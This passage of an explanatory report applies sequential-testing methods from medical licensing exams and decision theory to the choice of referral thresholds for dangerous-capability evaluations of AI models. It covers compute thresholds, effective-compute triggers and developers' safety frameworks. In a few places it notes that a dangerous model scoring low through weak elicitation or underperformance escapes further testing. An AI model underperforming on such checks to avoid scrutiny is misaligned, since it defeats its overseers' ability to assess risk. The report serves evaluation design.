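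Pell and colleagues also estimated that this final design would cost £95,300 a year, compared with £124,000 for the old system, which had a main examination and a retest of 18 stations each. They assumed 250 students, with 10 taking the old retest and 40 taking the new second part, so examiners would see 3,480 station performances instead of 4,680. More than half of the saving, £16,400, comes from hiring one fewer examination centre, so a school that already fits into one building would save less. But the examiners are doctors who give up clinical work, and Pell and colleagues think the true saving may be a good deal larger because the doctors' time is hard to price.

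### The Canadian trial

The Medical Council of Canada had tried a sequential design much earlier and on a national scale. Its clinical licensing examination normally had 20 ten-minute stations (Reznick, Dauphinee and colleagues, *An OSCE for Licensure*, 1997), and its reliability had ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 (*The Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examination Part II*, 1997). Stakeholders wanted the examination to cost less, and in 1997 the Council gave 1,796 candidates at 14 sites a first part with only ten stations.

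*A Sequenced OSCE for Licensure* (Smee, Dauphinee and Blackmore, 2003) reports that the new format saved a significant amount of money and was statistically acceptable. The ten stations had a reliability of 0.66 and the marks had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the standard error of measurement was 4.7 × √0.34, or about 2.7 points. That error is large for marks so close together, but it is acceptable in the first part of an exam if the examiners call back enough candidates for the second.

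Only 1.7% of first-time Canadian candidates failed the examination in 1997, the lowest rate since 1992. In the three earlier sittings that Reznick and colleagues describe, between 4% and 7% of first-time candidates failed. The second part may have lowered the rate by passing competent candidates who had done poorly on the first, as it later did at Leeds. It is equally possible that the short first part let incompetent candidates through, or that the 1997 candidates were strong. The failure rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

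The Council gave up the design after one sitting for reasons other than its accuracy. Homer and colleagues put the decision down to tight timetables and the difficulty of organising the examination across such a large country. Smee and colleagues add that many candidates and teachers reacted badly. They suggest that the lessons most likely to apply elsewhere are logistical and political.

Leeds took the warning seriously and introduced the design gradually. It needed experts who could analyse the first part quickly, so that students would soon know whether they had to return. Staff also spent time reassuring recalled students that they had not failed. Pell and colleagues report, on anecdotal evidence, that students much preferred the new system.

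### Tests that stop when the verdict is clear

Leeds checks once whether it has enough evidence, but a computer can check after every question. The American nursing examination, the NCLEX, has done so since 1994. Twenter reports that nearly 330,000 people took the version for registered nurses in 2025.

The *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), published by the national council of nurse licensing boards (NCSBN), gives the current rules. After each answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and picks a question that the candidate has about a 50% chance of getting right, because easier or harder questions would reveal less. Every candidate must answer at least 85 questions. The exam then ends as soon as the computer can place the candidate above or below the passing standard with 95% certainty, which is how most candidates finish.

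If a candidate is still too close to the standard for a decision after 150 questions, the computer drops the 95% requirement and passes the candidate if its best estimate is at or above the standard. If the five hours run out first, the computer also uses its best estimate, unless the candidate has answered fewer than 85 questions, in which case the candidate fails. The examination therefore always produces a result, but the results for candidates closest to the standard are the least certain.

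A rough calculation shows how close they are. On the simplest statistical model for such tests, the standard error of the ability estimate after n well-chosen questions is 2/√n. (The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer.) After 85 questions that is 0.22, so a 95% interval reaches about 0.43 either side of the estimate. An ability 0.43 above the standard corresponds to answering 60% of questions pitched exactly at the standard. After 150 questions the figure is 58%. The last 65 questions therefore narrow the zone of doubt only slightly, which is a good reason to have a maximum. (The real examination includes some unscored questions and some with partial credit, so its exact figures will differ.)

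Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Weitzman tried on Navy records, is an older way to decide when to stop testing. It keeps a running ratio of the evidence for competence to the evidence against it. If competent candidates get 80% of questions right and incompetent ones get 60%, each right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

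If the examiners accept a 5% chance of passing an incompetent candidate and a 10% chance of failing a competent one, the candidate passes when the ratio reaches 18 and fails when it drops to 0.105. Here is the run of a candidate who gets the fourth and ninth questions wrong and all the others right:

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.19 |
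| 8 | 7 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 1.87 |
| 16 | 14 | 2 | 14.03 |
| 17 | 15 | 2 | 18.71 |

The candidate passes after question 17. A second candidate who answered four of the first nine questions correctly would have a ratio of 0.099 and fail at that point.

By Wald's approximations, a competent candidate needs about 26 questions on average and an incompetent one about 19. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 45 for everyone. A candidate who gets 70% right needs about 32 questions on average and sometimes far more, because the ratio drifts up and down with no clear direction. Examiners therefore set a maximum here too.

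The saving depends on the figures of 80% and 60%. If incompetent candidates actually get 70% of questions right, the error rates that the examiners chose no longer apply to them, and far more than 5% of them will pass. NCSBN can rely on its figures because it first tries out every new question on a large sample of candidates without counting their answers.

### What carries over to AI models

The written rule is the easiest part for an AI developer to copy. NCSBN decides before the exam what happens if the evidence is still unclear at the end, and a candidate who has answered too few questions fails. A developer could state in advance what the verdict will be if the specialists run out of time before a launch. The Canadian trial suggests also deciding in advance how to explain a referral, because people may take it to mean that the model has been found dangerous.

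A referral cut with a margin for error also carries over, but only in part. Leeds calculated its SEM from the marks of more than 200 students who had followed the same course and sat the same stations. A developer has only a handful of models, many of them versions of one another, which is too few to learn much about reliability. It can still use a single model's answers to estimate how much the score would vary with the choice of questions. A model that solves 13 of 40 problems has a standard error of about three problems, so it could easily score 10 or 16 on a similar set. In the invented example of the biology test, however, better elicitation raised the same model's score from 13 to 26, a gain of more than four times that error, so a margin of 2 SEM that allows for an unlucky set of questions would not make up for weak prompts.

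Pooling works only when stations are interchangeable, so it would carry over to AI assessment only if the developer's second stage were more problems of the same type. The Spearman-Brown formula does not apply to a second stage of a different kind, such as a laboratory study. Running the same 40 problems ten times makes the score steadier but does not replace adding new problems, because if the set was leaked or badly chosen, the ten scores will be consistent and still wrong.

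The medical schools also have an agreed standard. Their examiners are working doctors who know what a barely adequate new doctor looks like, and borderline regression turns that knowledge into a pass mark. For nurses, NCSBN's board reconsiders the standard every three years with advice from a panel of experts. Nobody has comparable experience of AI models that are only just dangerous, so nobody knows what share of the problems such a model would solve. Without that figure, evaluators cannot confidently calculate Wald's ratio for an AI model.

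The most important difference is what happens after underperformance in the first stage. A competent student who underperforms is recalled, and the extra stations can correct the mistake, as they probably did for most of the nine students rescued at Leeds in 2011. If a dangerous model underperforms, testing ends before the confirmatory stage.

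## Where to set the first-stage cut

The best referral cut depends on how bad a miss and a false alarm would be and how much the specialists' work costs. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors a method for such decisions. A doctor who suspects a disease can leave the patient alone, order a test, or treat at once, and the best choice depends on how probable the disease is.

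An AI developer has similar options after a model's first-stage result. It can clear the model, send it for a confirmatory assessment, or restrict it at once by applying the stronger safeguards without further assessment.

### The cost of each choice

Let p be the probability that a model is above the capability threshold, given its first-stage result. L is the loss from a miss, F is the loss from a false alarm, and K is the loss from running a confirmatory assessment, including the delay to the release. Only the ratios between these losses matter, so they can be in any common unit.

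If the developer clears the model, it pays L when the model turns out to be dangerous, which happens with probability p. If it restricts the model, it pays F when the model turns out to be harmless. If it orders a confirmatory assessment, it always pays K, and it may still pay for a mistake by the second stage:

cost of clearing = pL

cost of restricting = (1 − p)F

cost of confirming = K + p(1 − Se₂)L + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₂)F

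As an invented example, set L at 1,000, F at 20 and K at 2. A miss is then as bad as 50 false alarms, and a false alarm costs as much as ten assessments. The second stage has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, as in the earlier example of 100 models. The average costs for four models would be:

| Probability of being above the threshold | Clear | Confirm | Restrict | Cheapest choice |
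|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 3.1 | 20.0 | Clear |
| 1% | 10.0 | 4.0 | 19.8 | Confirm |
| 5% | 50.0 | 8.0 | 19.0 | Confirm |
| 20% | 200.0 | 22.8 | 16.0 | Restrict |

The cheapest choice changes twice as p rises. Setting the cost of clearing equal to the cost of confirming and solving for p gives the lower cut. Doing the same for confirming and restricting gives the upper one:

lower cut = (K + (1 − Sp₂)F) / (Se₂L + (1 − Sp₂)F) = 3/901 = 0.33%

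upper cut = (Sp₂F − K) / (Sp₂F + (1 − Se₂)L) = 17/119 = 14.3%

The developer should therefore clear models with less than a 0.33% chance of being dangerous, examine those between 0.33% and 14.3%, and restrict those above 14.3%. Without a second stage, it would need only one cut, at F/(F + L), or 1.96%. With the second stage, the developer examines a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous, which it would otherwise have cleared, and a model with a 5% chance, which it would otherwise have restricted.

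Examining the most suspicious models would waste money, because the developer should restrict them whatever the specialists find. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and the specialists find nothing. Because they miss one dangerous model in ten, that chance only falls to 2.6%. This is still above 1.96%, so the developer should restrict the model anyway.

Educational testers can apply a version of the same rule after every question. In Vos's *A Bayesian procedure in the context of sequential mastery testing*, the tester classifies a student as a master or a nonmaster of the subject, or asks another question, depending on which option has the lowest expected loss. Further testing itself counts as a loss.

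### What moves the two cuts

The next table changes one value at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| | Clear below | Restrict above | Cut without a second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.33% | 14.3% | 1.96% |
| L = 100 | 3.3% | 58.6% | 16.7% |
| L = 10,000 | 0.033% | 1.7% | 0.20% |
| K = 0.5 | 0.17% | 15.5% | 1.96% |
| K = 10 | 1.2% | 7.6% | 1.96% |
| Se₂ = 0.99 | 0.30% | 58.6% | 1.96% |
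| Se₂ = 0.50 | 0.60% | 3.3% | 1.96% |

If a miss is ten times as bad, the lower cut falls to about a tenth of what it was. Better specialists raise the upper cut a great deal, because a clean result from them is stronger evidence, but they hardly affect the lower one. A developer that improves its confirmatory assessment should therefore extend it mainly to models that it would previously have restricted without one.

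A more expensive assessment narrows the middle zone from both sides until the two cuts meet. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025), Böttcher and Felder show that a test is worth most to a patient whose probability of disease is exactly at the single cut, where doing nothing and treating are equally good. In the notation used here, a confirmatory assessment can be worth its cost only if:

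K < (Se₂ + Sp₂ − 1) × LF/(L + F)

With the original values, the limit is 0.85 × 19.6, or 16.7. If an assessment costs more than that, the developer should always decide on the first-stage result alone.

The limit hardly depends on how bad a miss is. LF/(L + F) is always less than F, so even an infinite L would raise the limit in this example only from 16.7 to 17. This is because the developer can always avoid a miss by restricting the model, for a loss of at most F. If the extra safeguards are cheap and a six-week delay is expensive, the developer should apply the safeguards and skip the examination, even for a capability that could kill many people.

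Testing can also not be worthwhile because the condition is too rare. In Böttcher and Felder's prostate cancer example, a biopsy benefits a man with cancer four times as much as it harms a man without it. The available tests are then worthwhile for men whose probability of cancer is between roughly 10% and 50%. But the ten-year probability for German men is 2.5% at age 55 and 6.7% at 75, so on these figures doctors should not test men from the general population.

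### From probabilities to test scores

A developer needs to know how likely a model with a given score is to be dangerous. If it had reliable records, it could count how many models with that score were dangerous. Suppose it had records for 2,000 models that took the 40-problem biology test, of which 100 are above the threshold. As in the first example, a cut of 16 catches 90% of the dangerous models and clears 80% of the others.

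| Problems solved | Models above the threshold | Models below it | Share above | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Clear |
| 8–15 | 9 | 520 | 1.7% | Confirm |
| 16–23 | 30 | 280 | 9.7% | Confirm |
| 24–31 | 40 | 80 | 33% | Restrict |
| 32–40 | 20 | 20 | 50% | Restrict |

With these costs, the referral cut should be 8 and not 16. The developer should also restrict any model that solves 24 or more, including the one in the first example that solved 26 and went to the specialists. The total costs of four policies show how much this matters:

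| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Assessments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict from 16, no second stage | 10 | 380 | 0 | 17,600 |
| Confirm from 16 | 19 | 19 | 470 | 20,320 |
| Confirm from 8 | 10.9 | 45 | 999 | 13,798 |
| Confirm from 8 to 23, restrict from 24 | 4.9 | 140 | 839 | 9,378 |

Adding a second stage while keeping the cut at 16 raises the total cost. The specialists remove 361 false alarms but wrongly clear nine dangerous models, which adds more to the total than removing the false alarms saves. The second stage lowers the total cost if the developer either lowers the referral cut to 8 or skips the specialists and restricts every model that solves 24 or more. The second change alone would bring the total cost to 15,900, and making both changes gives the lowest total.

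These totals assume that the specialists are equally accurate at every score. But a dangerous model may score low because the first stage used weak elicitation. If the same team examines it again with the same methods, the second stage will probably miss it more than one time in ten. Referring low scorers is then less useful than calculated, unless the second stage uses better elicitation than the first.

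The right referral score also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of models were above the threshold and the test worked just as well, a model that solved 8 to 15 problems would have a 0.33% chance of being dangerous, almost exactly at the lower probability cut. The referral score would rise to about 16, and the developer would restrict only models that solved 32 or more. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study in rural Burkina Faso, deals with a changing base rate by calculating the two probability cuts and comparing them with the probability of malaria for each age group and season. A developer could likewise set a lower referral score for a new model trained with far more computing power than for a minor update to an old model.

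### Simpler rules

Testers who lack such records, or who don't want to quantify the harm of a disaster, can use one of several simpler rules. One is to fix the sensitivity and accept the resulting number of referrals. In the example of 2,000 models, a target of 90% puts the cut at 16 and refers 470 models, while a target of 99% puts it at 8 and refers 999. The last few points of sensitivity often require this large an increase in referrals. *Reducing cost in sequential testing* (2013) compares medical tests that must keep all their sensitivity with tests that may give up 0.1% or 5% of it, and finds that giving up this sensitivity affects the cost of testing much more than the accuracy.

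A sensitivity target is easy to explain and doesn't require a base rate, but nobody can check it without a supply of dangerous models. To be 95% confident that a test catches at least 95% of them, a developer would have to run it on 59 dangerous models and see it flag every one.

Examiners often use a margin of error instead. Leeds, for example, set its first cut at 2 SEM above the pass mark. Pell and colleagues chose that margin because earlier data suggested it would stop almost every incompetent student from finishing early. It would also catch nearly all the students who had enough marks but had passed too few stations. If errors are normally distributed, a student whose true ability is at the pass mark has a 16% chance of scoring more than 1 SEM above it, a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2 SEM above it and about a 0.1% chance for 3 SEM. Choosing a 2 SEM margin therefore means aiming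 for a sensitivity of nearly 98% for borderline students, and a higher one for students further below the pass mark.

The margin usefully adjusts to the quality of the test. A short or unreliable test has a larger SEM, so more people fall inside the margin. But its size doesn't depend on how much harm a miss would do, and someone still has to choose between one SEM and three. The margin also doesn't allow for weak elicitation.

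The number of specialists may also determine where the cut falls. A team that needs six weeks per model can examine eight in a year, and a developer might send it the eight highest scorers. The cut then depends on which other models are in the queue, and in a year with many strong models, a dangerous one might rank ninth and go unexamined.

Examining the highest scorers first can also be the wrong order. In the example of 2,000 models, the developer's best choice without an examination is to clear a model that solved 8 to 15 problems and restrict one that solved 16 to 23. Before counting its own cost, an examination saves an average of 14.3 on a model in the lower group and 7.5 on one in the higher group. When there are few examination places, the developer should therefore give them to the models it is most undecided about. This holds only if it will restrict the high scorers it has no time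 to examine. If it would release them, it should examine them first.

The remaining rule is to lower the cut to allow for what a model may gain after the test, from updates or better elicitation. If scores on the biology test have been rising by two problems a month and the next test is three months away, the cut should be six problems lower than for a model that never changed. Suppose a barely dangerous model would solve 24 problems on average, with an SEM of 3. Subtracting 2 SEM (six problems) for luck and another six problems for growth gives a cut of 12. A longer test would reduce the margin for luck, but the developer can reduce the margin for growth only by testing more often.

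None of these rules replaces the others. A developer with few specialists still needs to know how many dangerous models it is likely to miss, and a developer that adds a margin for growth first has to estimate how a dangerous model would score today.

### How long and how strict the first test should be

Medical educators have tried out different first stages on the records of ordinary examinations, in which every student sat every station. They treat some of the stations as the first part and count the students who would have passed on those stations alone but failed the full examination. They couldn't count these misses in a real sequential examination, because students who pass the first part don't sit the rest.

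Colliver, Vu and Barrows (1992), in *Screening test length for sequential testing with a standardized-patient examination*, used the results of an examination in which actors played the patients. Five classes of final-year students at Southern Illinois University took it from 1987 to 1991. For each length of first part, the researchers plotted a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how the rates of correct and incorrect results change as the cut moves. They found that a first part a third as long as the full examination could be accurate enough if the cut was slightly above the average pass mark for its cases.

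Muijtjens and colleagues at Maastricht thought ROC analysis was the wrong way to choose the cut. It normally balances misses against false alarms, but a false alarm in the first part of a sequential examination only means that a competent student has to take more stations. In *Sequential testing in the assessment of clinical skills* (2000), they therefore developed a method that minimises a weighted sum of misses and referrals.

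Researchers tried two-stage testing on two-day examinations from 1994–95, treating the first day as the first stage. For students in their first four years, the best cut was a score of 75%. It would have sent 26% of them to the second day, and 0.2% of those it cleared would have failed the complete examination. For sixth-year students, the best cut was 80%, which would have sent 11% to the second day and cleared nobody who would have failed the complete examination. Testing time would have fallen by 30% to 40%. The cuts had to be strict because passing the first day was a good predictor of the final result, but failing it was a poor one. Fewer than 60% of the students who failed the first day failed the whole examination.

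The 0.2% is a share of the cleared students. The share of incompetent students who were wrongly cleared is larger, because there are far fewer incompetent students than cleared ones. If 5% of the younger students failed the complete examination, for instance, the first day would have missed about 3% of the students who failed.

Regehr and Colliver replied in 2003 that the two approaches give the same answer under certain conditions. In *ROC and Loss Function Analysis in Sequential Testing*, Muijtjens, Van Luijk and Van Der Vleuten (2006) disputed the assumptions behind those conditions but accepted that testers can use ROC analysis if they modify it to fit the new loss function.

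The cost formulas support the Maastricht side on the main point. Ordinary ROC analysis assigns a cost of F to every harmless model that the first stage flags, but the developer's actual cost is K plus a small chance of F. A common version of ROC analysis picks the cut with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the example of 2,000 models, that cut is 16, while minimising cost gives 8. If the second stage never made a mistake, the lower cut would be K/L, the cost of an examination divided by the cost of a miss.

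The other two studies looked at the length of the first part and the choice of stations as well as the cut. *Sequential testing in a high stakes OSCE* (Currie, Sivasubramaniam and Cleland, 2016) used the results of 388 Aberdeen students who sat a 15-station final examination in 2013 or 2014. The researchers drew 5,000 random selections of 6 to 14 stations, applied them to random groups of 100 students, and compared each result with the outcome on all 15 stations. They considered eight stations a reasonable compromise, with a sensitivity of 88–89% and a specificity of 83–86%.

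Examiners disagree about which error each of those words refers to, but the difference matters little here. An eight-station first part would clear 11% to 17% of students who fail the full examination and recall a similar share of those who pass. That miss rate is high for a final medical examination. Aberdeen's 2021 procedure has 12 stations in the first part.

Currie and colleagues also found that margins of 1, 2 and 3 SEM gave similar results. This is surprising, since the band between 1 and 2 SEM alone held 7% to 11% of the students in the three Leeds examinations. The finding also seems at odds with *Introducing a Model for Optimal Design of Sequential Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* (Mortaz Hejri, Yazdani and colleagues, 2016), which reports that the cut made a significant difference. Mortaz Hejri and colleagues used two sets of results from a ten-station examination to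 build first parts that differed in the number of stations, the way they were chosen, and the cut.

Half of these first parts had no misses. The researchers called a first part desirable if it had no misses, it cleared at least half the students, and at least a quarter of the students it referred went on to fail. Twenty designs met that standard. The best approach was to choose stations that separate strong students from weak ones and to set a fairly strict cut.

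Three of the four studies therefore support a cut above the ordinary pass mark, and in the fourth the size of the margin made little difference. But all four probably overstate how well a short first part would work in a new examination, because marks from the first part also count towards the full result. Even if scores were pure luck, one day's marks would correlate at 0.71 with the total for two equally long days.

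Few students fail, so a count of zero misses is weak evidence. If ten students in a class fail the full examination, a first part that misses one such student in ten on average will show no misses about 35% of the time. If researchers try many designs on the same students, some will do well by luck, so a school should check its chosen design on another year's results before relying on it.

### Choosing a cut when the numbers are guesses

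Nobody can estimate within a factor of ten how much harm would result from missing a dangerous AI model. Most models that could help with a weapon might never do so, but one might contribute to a catastrophe. A 1% chance of a loss of 1,000,000 is an expected loss of 10,000, ten times the value of L in the example. The base rate is just as uncertain. A critic could fairly say that putting such guesses into a formula only makes the result look scientific.

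But a developer that sets a cut without the formula still implicitly assumes values for these numbers. In the biology test, the cut of 16 clears models that have a 1.7% chance of being dangerous and refers models that have a 9.7% chance. If an assessment has a loss of 2 and a false alarm a loss of 20, this cut makes sense only if the loss from a miss is between about 33 and 195. The cut is therefore too high for a developer that thinks a miss is worse than ten false alarms.

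People can also adopt such values without noticing. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology advised doctors not to test for stable coronary artery disease if its probability was below 15% or above 85%. It reasoned that the tests are wrong about 15% of the time, so outside this range they would cause more wrong diagnoses than they prevented. Böttcher and Felder point out that this treats leaving a sick patient untreated as no worse than treating a healthy one, and leaves out the cost of the test. With L = F, K = 0 and 85% accuracy, the formulas give cuts of exactly 15% and 85%.

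Research on tuberculosis offers some evidence that experts estimate the harms behind a cut more reliably than they choose the cut itself. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that asked health workers how probable the disease should be before they treat it. The average answer was 52.5% among 28 workers in Rwanda and 25% among 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Calculations from the harms of the disease and its treatment put the figure between 2% and 12%. A cut of 52.5% would be right only if treating a healthy person were slightly worse than leaving someone with tuberculosis untreated. The workers' own estimates of the separate harms led to much the same low cuts as figures from the medical literature, so the gap appeared when they combined the harms into one number.

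The health workers may still be right. De Rooij and colleagues note that clinicians seem to consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than one caused by the disease, and that the standard formula leaves out regret and pressure on scarce resources. Someone who holds those values on reflection should include them when weighing the harms. The same bias could be dangerous in an AI company, where people see the harm of a delayed launch immediately but may never trace the harm of a miss to the decision that allowed it.

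Indirect questions can give better guesses than asking for L directly. Böttcher and Felder took one of their ratios from a urologist who said he would perform at most ten ultrasound examinations to find one cancer, if the test were perfect. A developer could ask its safety staff how many six-week assessments they would run to catch one dangerous model. The values in the example imply an answer of 500.

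Another way to find the cut is to give decision-makers invented cases and see what they decide. Boyles did this with doctors in South Africa, varying the probability of tuberculosis at random, and worked out their cuts from their choices. For hospital patients with HIV, the doctors would treat a stable patient only if the probability was at least about 80%, but would treat an unstable one at 3.4%. An AI safety committee could do the same before it has a real model and a launch date to consider.

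The remaining uncertainty about L has a fairly small effect on the referral cut. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 reduces the lower probability from 3.3% to 0.33%, but it moves the referral cut in the biology test only from 16 to 8, because the share of dangerous models rises so steeply with the score. At an L of 10,000, the test cannot clear any model, because even models that solve fewer than eight problems have a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, which is above the lower probability of 0.033%. A developer who believes a miss is that bad needs a more sensitive first test or has to send every model to the specialists.

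## First-stage triggers used for AI models

Today's triggers for AI models do not come with a cost calculation of this kind. Developers and regulators mostly refer a model for full examination because its training used a certain amount of computation, it has improved by a certain amount since the last examination, or it reached a certain score on automated tests. All of these are easier to observe than danger, but each can miss a dangerous model in a different way.

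### Training compute

The trigger in the European Union's AI Act is the easiest to apply because nobody has to run a test. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). The Act classifies such a model as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

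A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common approximation is six operations multiplied by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters and the same training text needs 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, though the two models would probably be about equally capable.

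Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the presumption at the same time by arguing that its model is an exception whose specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as having systemic risk. This rebuttal can only correct false alarms. To catch models that the threshold misses, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below it, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, but someone has to notice the model first.

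Compute has a major advantage over test scores because poor prompts and rushed testing cannot lower it. But the amount of computation needed for a given capability falls as training methods improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustration in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, so a model could have it while remaining far below the threshold. The Act also counts only the computation used in training, although a model can perform much better when it uses more computation to answer.

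If every new flagship model from the largest developers exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold does not help anyone decide which of them to examine first. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both laws. The framework covers models that fall under either definition, but OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

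Lawmakers had no known dangerous models to test these compute thresholds on, so nobody knows how sensitive the thresholds are. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Lowering it would catch more dangerous models that are small and efficient, but also many harmless ones.

### Growth since the last full assessment

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a trigger that compared each model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a "preliminary assessment" of whether the newer model was "notably more capable". A model qualified if it had gained at least a factor of four in "effective compute" on automated tests, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed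 no further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

Effective compute expresses a model's test performance as the amount of training computation expected to produce it. A model has made a fourfold gain if its scores improve as much as the developer would expect from training the earlier model with four times the computation. Suppose that scores rise by 5 points with each doubling of computation and that the last fully assessed model scored 50. A fourfold gain is two doublings, or 10 points, so the threshold for the comprehensive assessment is 60.

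Anthropic included no margin for measurement error in this rule. If the standard error of measurement is 2 points, a model with a true score of 62 will score below the cut about 16% of the time. Converting scores to compute adds more error, and Anthropic described tracking effective compute as an open research question.

Small gains add up under this rule because each new model is compared with the last fully assessed model, not the last release. Two successive gains of 2.5 times make a total gain of 6.25 times, so the second would trigger an assessment. But the trigger does not account for how close the earlier model was to the capability threshold. If that model was just below the threshold, a gain of 3.9 times may be enough to cross it.

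Anthropic's first policy, of 2023, dealt with this problem by requiring a buffer. The full tests had to give a warning while a model was still at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model just below the warning point could then grow fourfold before its next test and still reach only two-thirds of the dangerous level. In October 2024 the company dropped the factor of six but kept the fourfold trigger, so outsiders no longer had a stated buffer to compare the trigger with. According to the policy's changelog, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Staff made informal forecasts instead, and if a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

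The six-month rule covered improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools. Anthropic measured these in calendar time because it had no better metric. The first policy set the interval at three months, but the company doubled it because the shorter interval made teams test often but less thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public log of policy changes that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days late, which gave teams time to refine their elicitation. A trigger that fires too often can therefore make the tests that follow it less sensitive.

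A fixed interval also allows more growth in effective compute when progress is faster. In Anthropic's illustration, more computation and better algorithms together raise effective compute ninefold in a year, or threefold in six months. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, and the six-month increase would exceed the old buffer.

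Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite released in February 2026, removed the preliminary assessment. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, it also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. A similar rule applies within 30 days of a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. The policy does not give a numerical threshold for "significantly".

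The new arrangement is safer than the old one in that a small gain in score no longer permanently exempts a released model. The next Risk Report has to cover it, although Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group. Each report covers models up to a cutoff date as much as 30 days before publication, so a model released just after the cutoff might wait about seven months if staff wrongly judged it to be a minor advance. Anthropic would still publish a system card, its usual document of test results, at release.

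### Automated tests with preset scores

OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare test results with a fixed level instead of with an earlier model. OpenAI calls this level an "indicative threshold", a level of performance on an automated test, chosen in advance, that indicates a model may have reached a capability threshold. If the model stays below all the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that no further action is needed. If a result is higher, the group decides whether a Deep Dive is needed. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to the release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

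In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. This is the right way to interpret a sensitive first-stage test. OpenAI also wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is the same as sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged models that are above the threshold. A first-stage trigger does not need high precision. In the earlier example of 100 models, the trigger had a sensitivity of 98%, although only about one in seven of the models it flagged was dangerous.

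The Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially extends what its models can do. It applies to minor updates, and to small models that OpenAI trains to imitate larger ones, only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. Otherwise they are not tested, so someone has to notice the rise before running the tests that would measure it. This exemption is reasonable when a small model imitates one that passed easily, but riskier when the larger model was close to a threshold.

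Developers behind the frontier have more reason to begin with a check that takes few resources. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is a template under which such companies begin with preliminary, less demanding evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats which training runs to evaluate more fully as a matter for planning, along with early-warning indicators and planned increases in model size.

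Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early October. The April 2025 version defines indicative thresholds but does not give a threshold score for any test.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company assesses a new frontier model against its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, before the first external release. A later version needs another assessment only if it has either meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if the company also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To check for such changes, staff look at the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and they may also run light versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

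Requiring both conditions makes the trigger less sensitive, as the AND rule does. The condition about belief is the weaker of the two, because staff have to judge whether a model might be dangerous to decide whether to measure how dangerous it is. A light version of the tests helps only if it is sensitive enough to correct a wrong first impression.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" for its early warning evaluations. An alert means that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment, so the company has to set the threshold low enough to allow for improvement in the meantime. The threshold may rest on expert opinion as well as test scores, and the framework contains no numbers. The company can test more often or move the threshold if progress becomes too fast for the existing safety buffer. It can also move the threshold after an alert if closer analysis shows that the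 model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

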